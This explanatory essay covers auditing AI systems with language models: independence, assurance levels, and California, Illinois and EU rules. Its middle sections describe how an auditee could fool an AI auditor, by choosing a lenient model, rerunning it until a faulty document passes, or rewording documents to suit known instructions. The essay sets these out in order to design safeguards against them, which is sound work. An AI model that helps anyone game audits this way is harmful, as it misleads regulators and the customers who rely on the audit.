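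In the row about seasonal workers, the head of consumer lending has to enter a likelihood score before seeing the model's. They enter 4, and the model's score is 2. The lender's records then show that loan officers rush their reviews in busy weeks, so those reviews are not a reliable enough control to justify the model's lower score.

The score becomes 16, and the release stops. The lender can change how the system treats the months between jobs and have the model run the tests again, or it can ask the board to accept the risk. The person who signs the release records which option the lender chose.

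## Who answers for an audit done by AI

The person who signs the lender's release works for the lender, so customers and regulators may want a second opinion from someone who doesn't. Accuracy alone won't make them trust that opinion. They also need to know whether the auditor was independent, saw the real evidence and understood this kind of system. They need to know who signed the conclusion and who inspects the auditor's work.

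### What a model can supply

Competence is the easiest of these for a model to supply, because a company can measure it, for instance by planting faults for the model to find. But a model that is good at finding the lender's old bugs may still be bad at judging whether the lender has enough loan officers.

A model can also read far more evidence than a person, but it can read only what somebody gives it, and it has no right to demand more. An audit firm can get that right from a contract or a law. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields already do. A model can apply that rule, but a person has to defend the conclusion when the company disputes it.

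A model earns no salary from the company it audits and owns no shares in it, but the people who run the model may do both. If a lender under audit chooses the model, writes its instructions and picks the files it reviews, the lender is in effect auditing itself, regardless of who built the model. A model may also make the same errors as the system it audits if both come from the same developer, and rules on financial conflicts of interest would not prevent this.

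A model's signature would mean little, because the model has no licence to lose and nobody can fine it or take it to court. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing that found results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. A signature also tells readers whom to ask. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a web page about a new California law on AI audits, labels its summary of the law "verified September 15, 2026" without naming who verified it. The summary describes a state commission that appeared only in earlier drafts, while the enacted text further down the page gives the work to an existing agency.

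Models could do much of the work of inspecting auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating an audit takes people months but might take a model days. Someone with legal authority still has to act on the result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The study found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect produced better audits than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies.

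### When the auditee chooses and pays

Raji and colleagues collected evidence on audits from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the firm they were auditing did. Strict emissions-testing stations lose business because car owners who can choose a station tend to abandon those that fail their cars. Stations that can also sell owners other services are more likely to pass cars that don't meet the standard.

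The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a profitable client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 in response to scandals like this one.

An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch. Selling other services does not always do harm either, since one study found it had no effect on the quality of expert reports about takeovers. None of this research tested audits of AI, but the incentives are similar.

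Using a language model removes some of these pressures, since a fresh session has no memory of last year's audit and has nothing to sell the client. But it also lets clients shop for a lenient auditor at little expense or effort. On AIReg-Bench, o3 mini was far more lenient than GPT-5, so a lender that wanted a pass could choose o3 mini.

A lender could also run the same model repeatedly on a faulty document and submit only the best result. If the model passes the document 20% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will produce at least one pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real runs tend to repeat the same errors, which would lower that figure, but the lender could raise it again by rewording the document between runs.

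Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. For an AI auditor, that record should also specify the model, the instructions and the number of runs. Somebody other than the auditee should keep the record, because otherwise the auditee can discard runs whose results it dislikes.

The auditee can also weaken an audit by limiting its scope. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Raji and colleagues warn that if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, the audit may in practice be no different from a self-audit.

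They would prefer a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. Brundage and colleagues agree that a fee must not depend on the result, but add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still worry about the next contract. Other professions treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. That limit would be hard to apply to auditors of the most advanced AI, who have only a few possible clients. The paper called for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but California's two audit laws, passed in September 2026, still let the auditee pay.

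### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
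|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, with access to the system and a little internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules this time | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
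| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, and hardware that someone tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

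The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models or could sell such audits, so they may benefit if their recommendations become rules.

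Doing an audit faster does not automatically raise its level. A model could run AAL-1's tests overnight, but the conclusion would still rest on what the company had said about itself. In Anthropic's reviews of its own system cards, the reviewing model saw more internal discussion than an AAL-1 auditor normally would. The reviews still don't qualify for any level, because an outside party has to do the audit.

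Brundage and colleagues also describe how a true conclusion can mislead. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier internal tool, or test a version with safety filters that the company later relaxes. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. The lender updates its system every month. Under this rule, it could not keep showing customers its January certificate if the February update changed how the system scored applicants.

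The paper also describes a role for AI inside audits. A model could summarise records that are too sensitive for an outside auditor to read. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditor would depend on the summary. If the auditee chooses the model and writes its instructions, the summary deserves no more trust than any other statement by the auditee. The auditor could reduce this problem by choosing the model and inspecting a random sample of the originals under a confidentiality agreement.

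### What the laws require

As of December 2026, some laws require human oversight of AI, and others require or regulate audits of AI companies. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

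These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 will therefore apply to the lender's screening system. A model that audits that system would usually fall outside the article, because auditing code or documents is not a listed use. The person reading the model's report is still just as likely to accept a wrong answer.

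Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

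According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost, and at most 0.2% of any covered company's revenue, so bad publicity may worry these companies more.

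California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, doesn't require anyone to have an audit. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for recognising expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. These auditors may accept payment from the company they assess, but the payment terms can't depend on the result.

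A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must also:

- refuse to audit anything they substantially designed, built or operated for the auditee;
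- list in the report any part of the agreed scope they did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence;
- sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law;
- keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

California can remove an auditor who breaks these rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Raji and colleagues found that auditors need accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the auditee picks and pays the auditor. California's registration is a weaker check than accreditation, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

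Neither California law addresses auditors who use AI in their own work. Both define an "AI auditor" as a person or organisation that audits AI, so a language model cannot register as one. Some of the laws' general rules would still affect a firm that uses a model. The people assigned to an audit must together have the necessary skills, so a firm can't use a model to make up for skills they lack. A firm must also report gaps in the evidence, so it has to find out which files the model never opened.

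If the lender used Claude to write its risk register and an outside firm then used Claude to audit it, the same model would have audited its own draft. The legal rule against auditing one's own work would probably not forbid this, because the auditor is the firm, which did not write the register.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty under it. Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

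### How financial auditors use AI

For decades, financial auditors have used software to search company accounts. In July 2024, staff at the PCAOB, a US audit regulator, published a summary of their conversations with audit firms about generative AI. The firms were using it mainly for administration and research, and said their staff remained responsible for work done with it. The summary set no new rules, but PCAOB standards already make the partner in charge responsible for the audit.

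The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including advice on documenting the tools. It also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. If rich firms in a heavily regulated profession did not do this, smaller firms that audit AI systems are unlikely to do it unless somebody requires it.

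ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate from one of these bodies covers how an organisation manages AI in general, so the lender could hold one and still reject seasonal workers who would have repaid.

### Disclosing the model and its error rates

Someone who relies on an AI-assisted audit would want to know which model and version did the work and how often it makes mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work, and want automated methods to be open to inspection. The table compares California's rules with what this would mean for an audit done with a language model.

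| Subject | Required in California from 2029 | Proposed, or implied by the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A registered auditor signs the statement | A named lead auditor signs the findings |
| Model and version | No specific rule | The report names both, along with the instructions |
| Logs | Documents needed to show the basis of the results, for ten years | The full log, including discarded runs and filtered findings |
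| Error rates | The basis for any claims about accuracy | Measured precision and recall on similar cases |
| Inspection | The state may investigate complaints | An oversight body repeats some audits |

The rule on error rates applies only to auditors that make claims about the accuracy of their methods. They must explain the basis for those claims, but may leave out trade secrets. Under SB 813, organisations seeking recognition must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. When the agency writes the application rules, it could use this requirement to ask about language models.

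Logs are useful only if somebody can interpret them years later. Developers often retire a model within a year or two, so an inspector in 2035 might have the complete record of a 2029 audit but no way to run the same model again. The inspector could still check whether the evidence supported the conclusion if the firm had kept the evidence as well as the model's summary of it.

Full disclosure can also undermine the audit, because a lender that knows exactly which model and instructions the auditor uses can rewrite its documents until they pass. The auditor could avoid this by giving those details to the regulator immediately and publishing them after the audit. Disclosing error rates is less risky, because a lender that knows an auditor misses 20% of faults still does not know which ones.

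### If a signed audit is wrong

Suppose the lender operates in California and, in 2029, hires a registered firm to audit its screening system. The firm's model reads that a loan officer reviews every rejection, and it generates a report that human oversight is adequate. A partner at the firm signs the report. The officers later turn out to have been confirming rejections within seconds, and a group of seasonal workers sues the lender.

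The lender still has to answer for its decisions. If the firm followed a standard that the state had identified under SB 813, a court could consider the audit, but the audit would not settle the case. Earlier drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave companies more legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Lawmakers removed both provisions. If either had survived, a company could have gained legal protection by finding a lenient auditor, and language models would have made that search much cheaper.

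The audit firm is responsible for what it signs and could lose its registration if it broke the rules. Supplying the auditing model does not by itself give the company that built it any duties under either California law. The firm might try to recover money from that company, but the outcome would depend on their contract and general liability law.

Heavy liability could also drive good auditors away. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit firms are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, so the firms may refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as someone is still liable for the harm.

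Good faith in an AI-assisted audit should require more than forwarding the model's report. The partner could have asked for the system's logs and looked at how long each review took.
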